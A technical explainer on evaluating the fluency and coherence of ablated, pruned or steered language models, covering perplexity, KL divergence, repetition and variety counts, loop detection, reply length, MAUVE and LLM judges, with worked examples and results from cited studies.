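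The proof assumes a common type of transformer whose position embeddings are "compact", a mathematical condition that most embeddings in current use meet. It also assumes that the model confidently copies some string at every length. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that changing one bit of a long enough input hardly alters the model's predictions. Veličković and colleagues therefore flip one bit, and the model still writes the original string, which is now wrong in one place. Only that token has a high loss, and the finite precision of the computation limits how high it can be. Averaged over the whole string, its contribution to the loss approaches zero as the string gets longer.

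If a model copying 1,000 bits gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 at 999 positions and 0.001 at the other, its mean loss is 0.008 and its perplexity is 1.008. A perfect copy, with a probability of 0.999 at all 1,000 positions, would have a perplexity of 1.001.

The theorem shows that such failures exist but doesn't show how often they occur. Veličković and colleagues observed the predicted trend in Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary language model, using strings of zeros with and without a one at the end. The results were noisy because Gemma sometimes predicted an early end to the line or to its turn.

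Their second objection applies even without averaging over a long text. Perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. For a yes-or-no task in which a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the probability c, the mean loss is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.47, while one that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.85 has a loss of 0.42. The less accurate model has the lower perplexity because the more confident model has a loss of 4.6 nats on each mistake, which outweighs its extra correct answers.

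Veličković and colleagues then trained a small transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower loss were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and the accuracy score. On 128-bit strings, eight times the longest training length, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses.

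All of these models were intact, but ablation can plausibly change a model's confidence without changing its preferred tokens, because removing one term from the residual stream changes the relative size of the others. Perplexity might then rise because the model is less well calibrated, even though its greedy output stays the same.

Veličković and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper in which Fang and colleagues blame the averaging and propose computing perplexity only on key tokens. That would help with the flipped bit but not with misplaced confidence.

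### KL divergence: comparing whole distributions

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so it can miss changes elsewhere in the distribution. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares all the probabilities. If P is the intact model's next-token distribution and Q is the altered model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum covers every token i in the vocabulary. Suppose there are three tokens, and an ablation changes their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

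| Token | Intact | Altered | Rise in loss if this token comes next | Rise × intact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.099 | −0.220 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.373, so the KL divergence is about 0.37 nats. This is the average rise in loss when the next token comes from the intact model's distribution. The divergence is the same whichever token the text continues with, but the change in loss depends on that token. The loss doesn't change if the token is C, and it falls if the token is B.

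KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and computing it requires no correct answer. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues recommended it for knowledge editing in 2023 because, as Yang and colleagues explain, the usual locality score is computed only from the model's responses and leaves out the rest of the distribution.

#### The direction of the comparison

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number. In the example above, KL(Q‖P) is 0.40 instead of 0.37. The difference can be much larger when a token is likely under one model but has a probability near zero under the other.

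Suppose the intact model gives a sensible word probability 0.999 and a junk token 0.001, while the ablated model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.69 with the intact distribution first and 2.76 with the ablated distribution first. If instead the intact model is evenly split between two good words, and the ablated model gives one 0.999 and the other 0.001, the two values swap.

KL divergence gives more weight to options that the ablation removed when the intact model comes first. Reversing the order gives more weight to tokens that the intact model would almost never use, which makes the measure more sensitive to junk. Readers need to know which direction a paper used to interpret the KL it reports.

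#### KL and loss as checks on an intervention

An early example of this kind of check comes from steering. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads. They added αση to each selected head's output, where η is a direction associated with true statements, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the intervention strength. Too small an α would have little effect on truthfulness, while too large an α could damage the model's other abilities.

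To find a compromise, they measured the steered model's cross-entropy loss on a sample of web pages and the KL divergence between its predictions with and without steering. They took lower values to mean less change in the model's behaviour. They also used these measures to compare steering with fine-tuning. Training the model only on questions and truthful answers raised both values drastically, so they alternated it with training on ordinary web text.

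Both measures use teacher forcing, with the web pages as healthy context, so they can't show whether a long answer stayed coherent.

A small KL divergence is not always the best result, either. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) extends the method and tests it on LLaMA-2-7B, where accuracy on a multiple-choice truthfulness test had a local peak at a divergence of about 0.5. An average of 0.5 nats over ordinary text is a large change, larger than in the three-token example. Multiple-choice accuracy can stay high despite damage that ruins free text, so the peak shows that the target effect was strong there, but not that the model's writing was still usable.

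#### Which text, and which tokens

The meaning of a KL value depends on the text used to measure it. An ablation that removes a model's knowledge of chemistry should produce a large divergence on chemistry texts, because that is its intended effect. The same divergence on recipes would be a side effect. Averaging over both kinds of text would make the two effects harder to tell apart.

The format of the text also matters, because web pages are a poor test of a chat model if the ablated heads matter mainly when it replies to a user. Measuring KL on replies that the intact model wrote would cover that case, but not the contexts that the altered model's mistakes create. Only the altered model's own replies include those contexts, and KL measured on them has the same problem with loops as perplexity measured on generated text.

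Even on well-chosen text, a small average KL divergence can hide large changes at a few decisive tokens. Suppose an ablation barely affects 990 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, with a divergence of 0.001 at each. At the other ten, the intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.95 and the ablated model gives it 0.04, and both put the rest on the same wrong token. The divergence is 2.86 at each of these ten positions, but the average over the whole passage is only 0.03.

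The average KL divergence would also be about 0.03 if the ablation lowered the top token's probability from 0.70 to 0.58 at every position and raised a single alternative's from 0.30 to 0.42. Greedy decoding would then choose the same tokens as before. In the passage with ten bad tokens, it would make ten errors, perhaps all in names or figures. Reporting the largest per-token KL values, or the share of positions where the top token changed, would distinguish the two cases.

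### Generated-text perplexity

Scoring the altered model's own output addresses the main weakness of scoring fixed text, because the model has to continue from its own words. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *In-Context Editing* for edited versions of Llama2-7b-chat, using the original model as the scorer. They chose this measure because n-gram entropy, a common measure of word variety, often failed to penalize meaningless or repetitive sentences.

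In one of their examples, a reply correctly gives the location of Google's headquarters and then turns into Java code. Higher entropy is supposed to indicate better text, yet this reply had a higher entropy score than one without the code. On their perplexity measure, where lower is better, the reply with the code scored 39.7 and the other 3.1. Generated-text perplexity detects abrupt changes of subject or format well because the scoring model assigns them a low probability.

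The scoring model also doesn't expect the edit itself. If an experimenter teaches a model a new fact, a correct statement of that fact looks improbable to the original. Qi and colleagues therefore report a ratio:

PPL_r = PPL(continuation, given prompt and new fact) / PPL(prompt and new fact)

The numerator scores only what the model writes after the new fact. The denominator is less helpful because it is higher for stranger facts. If the continuation has a perplexity of 20, the ratio is 4 when the prompt and fact have a perplexity of 5, but 2 when they have a perplexity of 10, even though the continuation is equally predictable. Qi and colleagues also found that one fine-tuning method had a very low ratio after a long series of edits, but they dismissed that result because the method had failed to learn most of the edits.

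The same difficulty arises with ablation. A model that no longer refuses requests will write replies that the intact model assigns low probability to, even if they are well written. High perplexity could therefore mean that the text is bad or that the ablation worked.

#### Why good prose can score badly

Low perplexity means predictable text, and predictable text isn't always good. Suppose a 20-token reply includes the phrase "rivers carry salt to the sea", and each token has a probability of 0.5, giving a perplexity of 2. Replacing "carry" with "smuggle", which has a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity to 2.73 if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, yet a reader may well prefer the new version.

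The same thing happens on a larger scale when a program searches for the most probable text. Veličković and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Holtzman and colleagues, which found that nucleus sampling, a method that draws at random from the more probable tokens, produced better text than such a search, even though the sampled text had a lower likelihood.

The type of text also affects perplexity. *Mixture-of-Skills*, a study of training data, found that mathematics commonly had a lower perplexity than other kinds of text in three models, and ordinary language had the highest. If an ablation made a model answer in formulas instead of sentences, the perplexity of its answers could fall even though they had become harder to read.

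#### The repetition trap

Repetition loops are the most serious failure, because the worst text gets the best score. When an altered model samples a reply, the intact model's expected loss on each token is

entropy of the altered model + KL(altered‖intact)

Entropy measures how spread out the altered model's distribution is. In the three-token example, it is 0.90 after the ablation, and the divergence with the altered distribution first is 0.40, for a total of 1.30. A low total can mean the ablation changed little, but it also requires the altered model's choices to have little variety. When the altered model repeats itself in a loop, the entropy is close to zero because the model is almost certain what comes next, and the divergence is close to zero because the intact model has the earlier repetitions in its context and predicts another one.

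Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ShortOPD*, measured this in a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with about a quarter of its parameters pruned. The unpruned model's mean loss on the pruned model's output was 0.68 for ordinary tokens and 0.00003 inside loops. With these values, a reply of 200 ordinary tokens followed by 800 looped ones has a mean loss of

(200 × 0.68 + 800 × 0.00003) / 1,000 = 0.136

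and a perplexity of 1.15. The score keeps improving as the loop gets longer.

| Ordinary tokens | Looped tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.40 |
| 200 | 800 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 1.07 |

These figures apply the averages to every token, but the first repetitions probably have a higher loss, because the scoring model does not yet have enough of the pattern to predict from. Repetition in varied wording may never become so predictable. In another of Qi and colleagues' examples, a reply that restated the question in several different ways scored much worse than one that answered it directly.

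Measuring the divergence between the two models on this output has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it fell from 0.051 on ordinary tokens to 0.0014 in loops. Perplexity on fixed text avoids the problem only because human text rarely contains such loops, so it can't detect the model's tendency to produce them either.

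Experimenters should treat both unusually low and unusually high perplexity in generated text as warnings. Plotting the loss at each token of the reply, rather than averaging it, would show where any repetitive loop begins.

### A matched baseline

To tell whether a perplexity of 1.15 is suspicious, an experimenter needs to know what a normal reply would score. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a reference value by scoring steered and unsteered replies with the same unsteered model.

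They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. For each steered reply y to a question q, they computed

H = −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | y_<t, s⁺, q)

Here P is the unsteered model's probability and s⁺ is a system prompt that asks for good behaviour. The baseline applies the same calculation to a reply that the unsteered model wrote under s⁺. Both calculations use the same scoring model, system prompt and question, so a difficult subject or an unusual format should affect both scores. Herbster and colleagues report loss instead of perplexity because loss is easier to interpret as steering gets stronger.

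One study compared a method that adds the same vector at every token with two selective methods, which change only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. With the selective methods, the loss on Llama's replies was lowest near the strengths that best combined the desired trait with judged coherence. With the constant vector, this was also true for compassion, but for honesty the loss rose at higher strengths.

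This agreement is weaker evidence about text quality than it seems. The scoring model's prompt includes an instruction to be honest, so the model should assign a lower probability to a fluent lie than to a fluent confession. Part of the fall in loss near the best strength could therefore come from the replies becoming more honest rather than better written.

The baseline is also hard to match because the scoring model generated that text itself and so assigns it high probability. A good human reply would probably have a higher loss, so a gap between steered and unsteered replies does not prove damage. Adding human replies to the same questions as a second baseline would show how large a gap good writing can produce.

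The method can be applied to ablation without changes. The intact and ablated models answer the same prompts with the same decoding settings, and the intact model scores both sets of replies. The choice of scoring prompt could also help with ablations that are meant to change behaviour. For example, if the ablation stops a model from refusing requests, the scoring prompt could tell the intact model to comply, so that it assigns a higher probability to compliant replies.

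Herbster and colleagues scored only the first 50 tokens of each reply, to make replies of different lengths comparable. This also limits the repetition trap, since a loop that starts later can't lower the score, but it leaves the rest of the reply unexamined. When they steered Llama towards compassion with the constant vector, the average reply grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many replies probably reached it. The loss covered about 5% of a reply that long, and they found the change in length by counting tokens.

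## Counting repetition, variety and length

Simple counts can measure repetition, variety and length. They take little compute because they need only the text, not a second model to score it. They also detect repetition loops, where generated-text perplexity fails because the scoring model can assign a high probability to repeated words.

Researchers first used these counts on intact models. Holtzman and colleagues had described how generated text degenerates into repetition, and *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) found a similar tendency in single predictions. When a transformer was given human text as context, the token it predicted had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token. Human text also repeats many tokens, so a count is evidence of damage only if it exceeds the human level. In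 free generation, greedy decoding produced the worst repetition.

### Distinct words and phrases

The simplest count is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Distinct-n applies the same idea to n-grams, which are sequences of n words in a row:

distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio. Subtracting distinct-n from 1 gives an n-gram repetition score. Song and Zheng (2026) compute this score for four-word sequences in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*. Some programs count a model's tokens instead of words, which changes the scores.

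The sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.6. If a model writes it ten times, the text has 100 words but still only six different ones, and the ratio falls to 0.06. Distinct-2, the same ratio for pairs of adjacent words, also falls. One copy has nine pairs, six of them different. Ten copies have 99 pairs, and the only new one is "carrot if", where one copy meets the next, so distinct-2 is 7/99, or about 0.07.

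| Measure | One copy | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Four-word repetition score | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Share of different word pairs that recur | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Entropy of word pairs, in bits | 2.50 | 2.72 |

The fourth row comes from another repetition rate, which *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how models use pronouns, applied to whole generations. If V(n) is the number of different n-grams and V(n,1) is the number that occur exactly once, the share that recur is

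(V(n) − V(n,1)) / V(n)

The study prefers this rate to the type-token ratio because it captures repeated phrases as well as repeated single words. In the carrot example, however, the share of pairs that recur reaches 1 after three copies, so it is the same for three copies as for three hundred.

### What shuffling does to the counts

None of these measures tests whether the text makes sense. The good answer about the salty sea from the first section has 24 words, 20 of them different, for a type-token ratio of 0.83. The same words can be shuffled into this:

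"Sea the by salts rivers of behind water them rocks the leaves and stay dissolves to evaporation the out but rain sea carry salts."

Shuffling leaves the type-token ratio at 0.83, because the ratio doesn't depend on word order. Distinct-2 does, but it moves in the wrong direction, rising from 0.96 to 1. The original answer uses the pair "the sea" twice, so 22 of its 23 pairs are different, while in the shuffled version all 23 are.

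Training a model to repeat itself less can make its text worse in other ways. Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which penalizes a model for assigning high probability to repeated tokens. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) found that this reduced repetition, but that nearly all of the trained model's predictions late in a text were uncertain and that it could make frequent grammatical errors. Training differs from ablation, but repetition is counted the same way in both cases, and a low repetition score would not reveal those errors in either.

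### Text length and fixed windows

The type-token ratio also depends on text length. Common words such as "the" and "of" appear early and then repeat, so each additional sentence adds fewer new words. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which compares the writing habits of different language models, found that the ratio fell as answers got longer, while the number of different words rose. Ranking the models by either measure mostly ranked them by output length.

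Ablation can change the length of a model's replies, which makes type-token ratios misleading to compare. If an ablated model writes 50-word replies where the intact model writes 300, its type-token ratio will probably be higher even if its vocabulary has become poorer.

One remedy is to compute the ratio in overlapping windows of a fixed length, such as words 1 to 50, then words 2 to 51, and average the results. Every window has the same number of words, so long and short replies can be compared, provided each reply is at least as long as the window.

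The window has to be much longer than the loop, though. In the repeated carrot sentence, every window of ten words contains six different words, so the average is 0.6 whether the model writes the sentence twice or a thousand times. With windows of 50 words, it is 0.12. Detecting a repeated paragraph would take windows several times as long as the paragraph.

Another remedy is to cut every reply to the same number of words before counting. Keeping only the beginning misses loops that start later, and keeping only the end misses earlier loops from which the reply recovered. Plotting the ratio for each window would also show where in the reply the variety drops.

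### Entropy as a "fluency" score

Papers on knowledge editing often report a number called fluency that is really a measure of word variety. Qi and colleagues give the formula as

fluency = −Σ w_n Σ f_n(x) log f_n(x), for n = 2 and 3

Here f_n(x) is the fraction of the text's n-grams equal to x, and w_n is a weight. The inner sum is the entropy of the text's word pairs (n = 2) or three-word sequences (n = 3). It is zero if all the n-grams are the same and highest if they are all different.

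This score detects a model that repeats one word, but it can miss one that repeats a sentence. Entropy depends on the proportions of different word sequences, and repeating a sentence hardly changes them. In the carrot example, the entropy of word pairs rises from 2.50 bits for one copy to 2.72 for ten, because a new pair appears where the copies join. The entropy of three-word sequences rises from 2.50 to 2.91, so the fluency score goes up however the two entropies are weighted.

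Longer loops can still score fairly high. A 60-word passage that repeats no word pair has a pair entropy of 5.88 bits, and ten copies of it in a row have a pair entropy of 5.91 bits.

Qi and colleagues compared fluency scores for real outputs from edited models. A direct answer to a question about the head of the US government scored 538.34, while a reply that repeated the question in three different wordings before answering it scored 538.89. Of two replies about Google's headquarters, the one with Java code scored 572.03 and the one without it scored 527.31. The score measures only variety, and the code raises it by adding sequences that appear nowhere else in the reply.

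The problem also affects comparisons between methods. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, ROME had a higher fluency score than the method that Qi and colleagues proposed, 573.02 against 562.70, but a much worse perplexity ratio, 53.88 against 15.50. The fluency score did separate the methods clearly after a long series of edits had damaged some of the models, but a small difference in it is poor evidence that one model writes better than another. The same would be true of ablated models, since the formula uses only the text.

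### Finding a loop at the end of a reply

A count over the whole text doesn't distinguish a reply that ends in a loop from one that merely reuses many phrases. Zhang and colleagues built a detector for loops at the end of a reply. They used it while retraining pruned models, to avoid spending computation on long stretches of repeated text. It works as follows:

1. Take the last 512 tokens of the reply, or all of it if it is shorter.
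2. Choose a possible loop length p, from 1 to 10 tokens, and compare each token with the one p places earlier.
3. Reject that p unless at least 90% of the last 32 comparisons match.
4. Extend the stretch backwards for as long as at least 90% of all its comparisons match.
5. Report a severe loop if the stretch has at least 64 tokens and three full cycles, and also reaches either 128 tokens or 30% of the text examined.

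The third step checks the very end of the reply, so a reply that repeats itself and then finishes normally isn't counted as a loop. The reply doesn't have to end with a complete cycle, so the detector still works when a length limit cuts the loop off partway through.

The detector misses any loop whose cycle is longer than ten tokens, unless the cycle itself is nearly periodic. It would therefore miss the carrot sentence even if a model repeated it up to the length limit. Each copy has 12 tokens, counting one for each word, the comma and the full stop. The closest match within ten tokens is at a distance of six, where "you are a carrot" lines up with itself, but only two thirds of the tokens are the same.

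Loops in real model output can repeat long phrases. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examined text that intact models wrote with very little prompting and found degenerate text in 6.8% of the generations. The repeated phrases averaged 186 characters, or roughly 30 English words. The rate of degenerate text ranged across model families from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, so a 10% loop rate after an ablation could be a large increase for one model and no increase for another.

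### From loops to incoherent text

The retraining study also shows how the form of the damage changes as more of a model is removed. Zhang and colleagues pruned the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct, starting with the layers that changed the residual stream least. They measured each layer's change as one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output.

With four layers removed, the model solved 49.0% of the GSM8K maths problems in one attempt, but it solved 91.2% at least once in 64 attempts. The intact model solved 88.1% with a single greedy answer. Repeated attempts recovered much less of the lost performance on other tests.

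| Test | Pruned, one attempt | Pruned, best of 64 attempts | Intact, one greedy attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 49.0% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 17.7% | 58.6% | 89.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.7% | 20.1% | 75.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 6.6% | 35.0% | 80.5% |

Wen and colleagues found that pruning often makes short answers less likely without erasing them, and the GSM8K result extends this to whole solutions. The finding may not generalize to other tasks, though. On HumanEval's programming problems, the pruned model solved only about a quarter as many with 64 attempts at each as the intact model did with one.

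Removing nine layers, about a quarter of the parameters, reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 1.1%, and the model solved no programming problems. On a fixed set of 192 prompts covering maths, code and open-ended requests, 84% of its replies ended in a loop. One reply began with an instruction to reason step by step and then just repeated the word "step".

Zhang and colleagues then continued removing layers until none were left, with the same prompts and the same detector throughout. The damage went through three stages:

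- Up to about 12 layers removed, loops became steadily more common and distinct-2 fell. The model could still produce recognizable text, and looping was its main way of failing.
- From about 13 layers, the output broke down into unrelated fragments, such as pieces of words, punctuation and bits of code. Loops no longer formed, so the measured repetition dropped sharply, and distinct-2 rose towards the level of random text.
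- With 35 or 36 layers removed, the model repeated a single token, and the loop rate reached 100%.

In the second stage, a repetition score improves while the model gets worse. If an experimenter looked only at loops, a model in that stage with more than nine layers missing would seem to write better than one with nine missing. Adding distinct-2 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it improves at the same time.

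Generated-text perplexity fails in a different way, which makes it a useful partner. It is very low in loops, as the previous section explained, but should be very high for unrelated fragments, since an intact model would find almost every token improbable. The two measures together separate the cases that either one alone confuses:

| Output | Loop rate | Distinct-2 | Generated-text perplexity |
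|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Near the intact model's | Near the intact model's | Near the intact model's |
| Loops | High | Low | Very low |
| Unrelated fragments | Low | High | Very high |

The boundaries at 12 and 35 layers come from one model and one order of removal. Targeting important layers might produce fragments much sooner, and removing a few heads might never get past the first stage. The reversal is likely to be more general, because a model can only loop if it can still copy from its context, and enough damage should eventually destroy that ability.

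#### Why a damaged model might loop

Some attention heads, called induction heads, specialize in this kind of copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* that these heads can dominate the logits during repetition and effectively exclude the contributions of other heads.

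This suggests that ablating heads that normally compete with the induction heads could make loops more common, while ablating the induction heads themselves could make loops rarer. Ablating the induction heads could also take away the model's ability to reuse names and phrases from the prompt, in which case lower repetition would be a sign of damage rather than of good writing.

Repetition loops may also have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that similar-looking repetition came from different internal processes. When repetition arose naturally, attention went disproportionately to tokens that carry little information, which they interpret as a fallback when the model can't retrieve anything relevant. A repetition count doesn't distinguish between these processes, so it can't show which one an ablation has disturbed.

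### Replies that stop and replies that reach the limit

The share of replies that end before the length limit is easy to record, and a low share often indicates trouble, because a model stuck in a loop rarely stops. But a reply can also reach the limit because the task needs a long answer, and a damaged model can stop for no good reason.

Song and Zheng tested pruned versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They sampled 2,048 replies per problem from each version (61,440 in total per version), with a limit of 8,192 tokens per reply, and recorded whether each reply finished and whether its answer was correct.

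| Layers removed | Replies that stopped by themselves | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 42,787 |
| 30% | 7.1% | 226 |
| 40% | 16.4% | 7 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 2 |

The share of replies that stopped rose more than sixfold between 30% and 50%, while correct answers fell to nearly zero. The average reply shortened from 7,806 tokens at 30% to 1,564 at 60%. Without the accuracy figures, the shorter replies and higher stopping rate could be mistaken for a recovery.

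Ablation can also make replies longer. When Song and Zheng removed 30% of the feed-forward width from Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, its average reply on another maths test grew from 1,021 to 5,046 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 12.3%. A change in length is therefore a reason to look at the text, but it is not bad in itself.

#### Raising the limit

The intact Qwen model reached the token limit in a fifth of its replies, so the limit itself was affecting the results. Song and Zheng repeated the AIME test with twice the token limit. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, so they could prune experts as well as layers. Experts are small networks; each feed-forward block contains many of them, and only a few run for each token.

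| Version of the model | Cut off at 8,192 tokens | Cut off at 16,384 tokens | Accuracy, lower limit | Accuracy, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20.1% | 0.1% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| 30% of experts removed | 22.8% | 0.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% |
| 30% of feed-forward width removed | 42.5% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% of layers removed | 92.9% | 93.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With experts removed, nearly all the unfinished replies ended when given a higher length limit, and accuracy improved about as much as it did for the intact model. With layers removed, replies nearly doubled in average length and still didn't end. Repeating this comparison on an ablated model would be a simple way to tell long answers from endless ones.

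Zhang and colleagues separate cleanly truncated replies from looping ones without a second run. They count a reply as cleanly truncated only if it reaches the limit and their detector finds no severe loop at the end. They also record an effective length, the number of tokens before the loop starts. A 2,000-token reply that starts to loop after 150 tokens has an effective length of about 150, which describes its usable part better than its total length does. Both measures depend on the detector, which would miss a loop with a long cycle, so the reply would wrongly count as cleanly truncated.

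#### The bias of scoring only finished replies

Leaving out replies that the program cut off removes the ones most likely to be looping. Song and Zheng computed their repetition and similarity scores only on replies that stopped by themselves, and warn that these scores are of little use for judging the model when most replies don't stop.

After they removed 38% of the layers from a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, they found that only four of its 61,440 AIME replies stopped by themselves, so a repetition rate for that model would describe only those four replies.

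Leaving out unfinished replies can also cause a large bias in a bigger sample. Suppose 93% of an ablated model's replies loop until they reach the limit, and one in ten of the rest contains a loop but ends normally. The loop rate is 10% among finished replies and about 94% among all replies. Leaving out unfinished replies also lowers the average length, because they are the longest. Reporting each measure for all replies and for finished replies, along with the share that finished, makes the bias visible.

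Leaving out incorrect replies would not solve the problem either, since correct replies also contain repetition. Among finished AIME replies with the right answer, 64.8% from the intact GLM model contained some eight-word sequence at least three times. After Song and Zheng removed 19% of the model's layers, the figure was 88.8%. Long mathematical reasoning restates equations and conditions, so a repeated eight-word sequence isn't necessarily a loop. A threshold that suits short chat replies could flag most of these correct replies.

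#### Repetition penalties

Some decoding programs apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. The penalty can hide loops that an ablation causes, and it can also harm an intact model's output. Raising it from 1.00, which has no effect, to 1.05 reduced the intact GLM model's AIME accuracy from 32.5% to 25.1%. At 1.10, accuracy was zero and nearly every reply ran to the length limit. The intact Qwen model's accuracy barely changed with penalties up to 1.15. Comparing an ablated model with its intact version at the same penalty controls for part of the penalty's effect, but loops are easier to see with the penalty turned off.

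### Comparing many outputs

A model can write replies that each look normal but are all nearly the same. The counts described so far each measure a single reply, so they would not detect this. Detecting it means comparing replies with one another, or comparing the whole collection with a collection of reference texts.

#### Similarity between replies

Self-BLEU is a common measure of how similar a model's replies are to one another. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each reply with all the others as its references, then averages the scores. The average tends to rise with the number of replies, because each reply has more references to match, so a comparison between two models needs the same number of replies from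 each.

Song and Zheng use a simpler measure. They count the four-word sequences that two replies share. A sequence that appears three times in one reply and once in the other counts once. They then divide this count by the number of four-word sequences in the shorter reply. If one reply has 100 such sequences, another has 60 and they share 15, the overlap is 15/60, or 0.25.

In the GLM model, overlap and repetition could move independently. These figures are averages over two maths tests and two programming tests, for finished replies only:

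| Version of GLM-4.7-Flash | Replies with an eight-word sequence at least three times | Overlap between replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.2% | 0.316 |
| 19% of layers removed | 41.5% | 0.237 |
| 50% of experts removed | 16.9% | 0.249 |

Removing layers increased repetition within each reply but made the replies less similar to one another, as would happen if each reply repeated a different phrase. Removing experts reduced both repetition within replies and similarity between them. Neither result shows that the model found more ways to solve a problem, because replies also have low overlap when they give the same solution in different words or consist of unrelated fragments.

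These measures need the intact model's value for comparison, but no human text. They also need sampled replies, because greedy decoding gives the same reply to a prompt every time, so the overlap would be 1 even for the intact model. Comparing replies to different prompts avoids this, but the result then depends on how similar the prompts are.

#### Shifts in parts of speech

A program called a tagger can label each word as a noun, verb, article and so on, and an experimenter can compare the proportions before and after an ablation. This comparison can reveal some damage that doesn't show up in repetition counts. The string "rain salts rocks rivers sea water evaporation" has a type-token ratio of 1, but all seven words are nouns. In the full answer about the sea, 9 of the 24 words are nouns.

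The best reference for part-of-speech proportions is the intact model's replies to the same prompts, since a recipe and a proof use nouns and verbs in different proportions even when both are well written. A change in style can also shift the proportions. If an ablation makes a model answer in lists instead of sentences, the model will probably use fewer verbs and connecting words without becoming less fluent.

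This measure also fails to detect shuffling, which leaves the proportions the same as long as the tagger labels each word correctly. Counting pairs of labels, such as an article followed by a noun, would detect the change in order. But most taggers are trained on well-formed sentences and use the surrounding words to choose a label, so their labels become less reliable as the text gets worse.

#### MAUVE

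MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a reference collection. A language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering program groups similar vectors. P is the share of reference texts in each cluster, and Q is the share of generated texts. If the two collections are alike, P and Q are similar.

KL divergence could compare P and Q directly, but it becomes infinite if one collection has texts in a cluster where the other has none. MAUVE instead compares each of them with a mixture of the two:

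R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the program computes KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R) and converts each to a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−c · KL), where c is a fixed constant. It plots one number against the other, and the score is the area under the curve. The score is 1 when P and Q are identical and close to 0 when they hardly overlap. KL(P‖R) is large when the model rarely produces some kinds of text that the reference collection contains, and KL(Q‖R) is large when the model produces kinds that the collection lacks. Both would be large for a model whose replies have all become loops.

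MAUVE was designed to compare generated text with human text, but the intact model's replies may be a better reference for an ablated model. If the reference were human text, the score would also reflect differences between the intact model and human writers. Comparing a second set of the intact model's replies with the first gives the score to expect without damage, which is usually a little below 1 because the two samples differ.

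The score needs many texts, often thousands, because the cluster proportions are unreliable in small samples. It also depends on the number of clusters and the model that produces the vectors, so values from different set-ups aren't comparable. It gives only one number for the whole collection. If an ablation was meant to make a model less formal, its replies will move to different clusters and the score will fall, just as it would if the writing had got worse. Reading a few replies from the clusters whose share changed most is a quick way to find out which happened.

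## Judging fluency and coherence with classifiers and language models

Human readers notice shuffled words, contradictions and answers to the wrong question in an ablated model's replies, while word and phrase counts often miss them. But one experiment can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, so researchers usually have another model read them. An LLM judge is a language model that scores text against a written rubric. A classifier is usually a much smaller model trained to give one score or label, such as the probability that a text is grammatical.

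### Setting up a judge

A judge can only detect problems in the text it receives. The answer about whales in the first section is good English, and it fails only because the question was about salt. A judge that receives only the output would give it the top score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate prompt for each quality. Its fluency judge receives only the output, while its instruction-following judge also receives the instruction. Scoring each quality in a separate run also stops the score for one from affecting the score for another.

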